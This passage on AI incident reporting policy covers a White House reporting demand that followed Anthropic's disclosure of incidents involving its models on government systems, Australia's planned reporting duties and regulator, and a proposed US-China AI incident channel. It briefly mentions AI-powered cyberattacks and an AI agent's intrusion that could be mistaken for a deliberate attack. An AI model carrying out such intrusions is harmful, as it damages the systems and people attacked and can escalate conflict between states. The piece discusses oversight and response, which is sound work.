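Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its models on government systems, the White House went further and told developers that they must report incidents immediately, as Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires such reports, and that the task force behind the demand isn't a regulator. The demand therefore rests on political pressure, which may work better on companies that want government contracts than on others. On 12 November the task force discussed progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Its members also discussed a safe harbour that would let victims such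 as banks and power companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Australia is considering a stricter system. After the Services Australia breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, UA.News reports. The review asked the government to consider requiring companies to report AI incidents within a set time, and making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also promised a new AI safety regulator. If all of this becomes law, Australia will have a trigger, a judge and penalties, but the reported measures don't include an automatic pause.

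The agreement between the United States and China has the least detail. In September the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from each side. Before the leaders met again in November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. At that meeting the leaders reached an understanding that people must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included it.

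A channel doesn't need a judge or a penalty to be useful. The same Straits Times article cites a researcher, Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A prompt call could help, even if it only persuaded the other side to wait a few hours. Both governments would need to agree which events require a call and make sure the message reaches the people monitoring for attacks, as Norway's warning about its 1995 research rocket launch failed to do.
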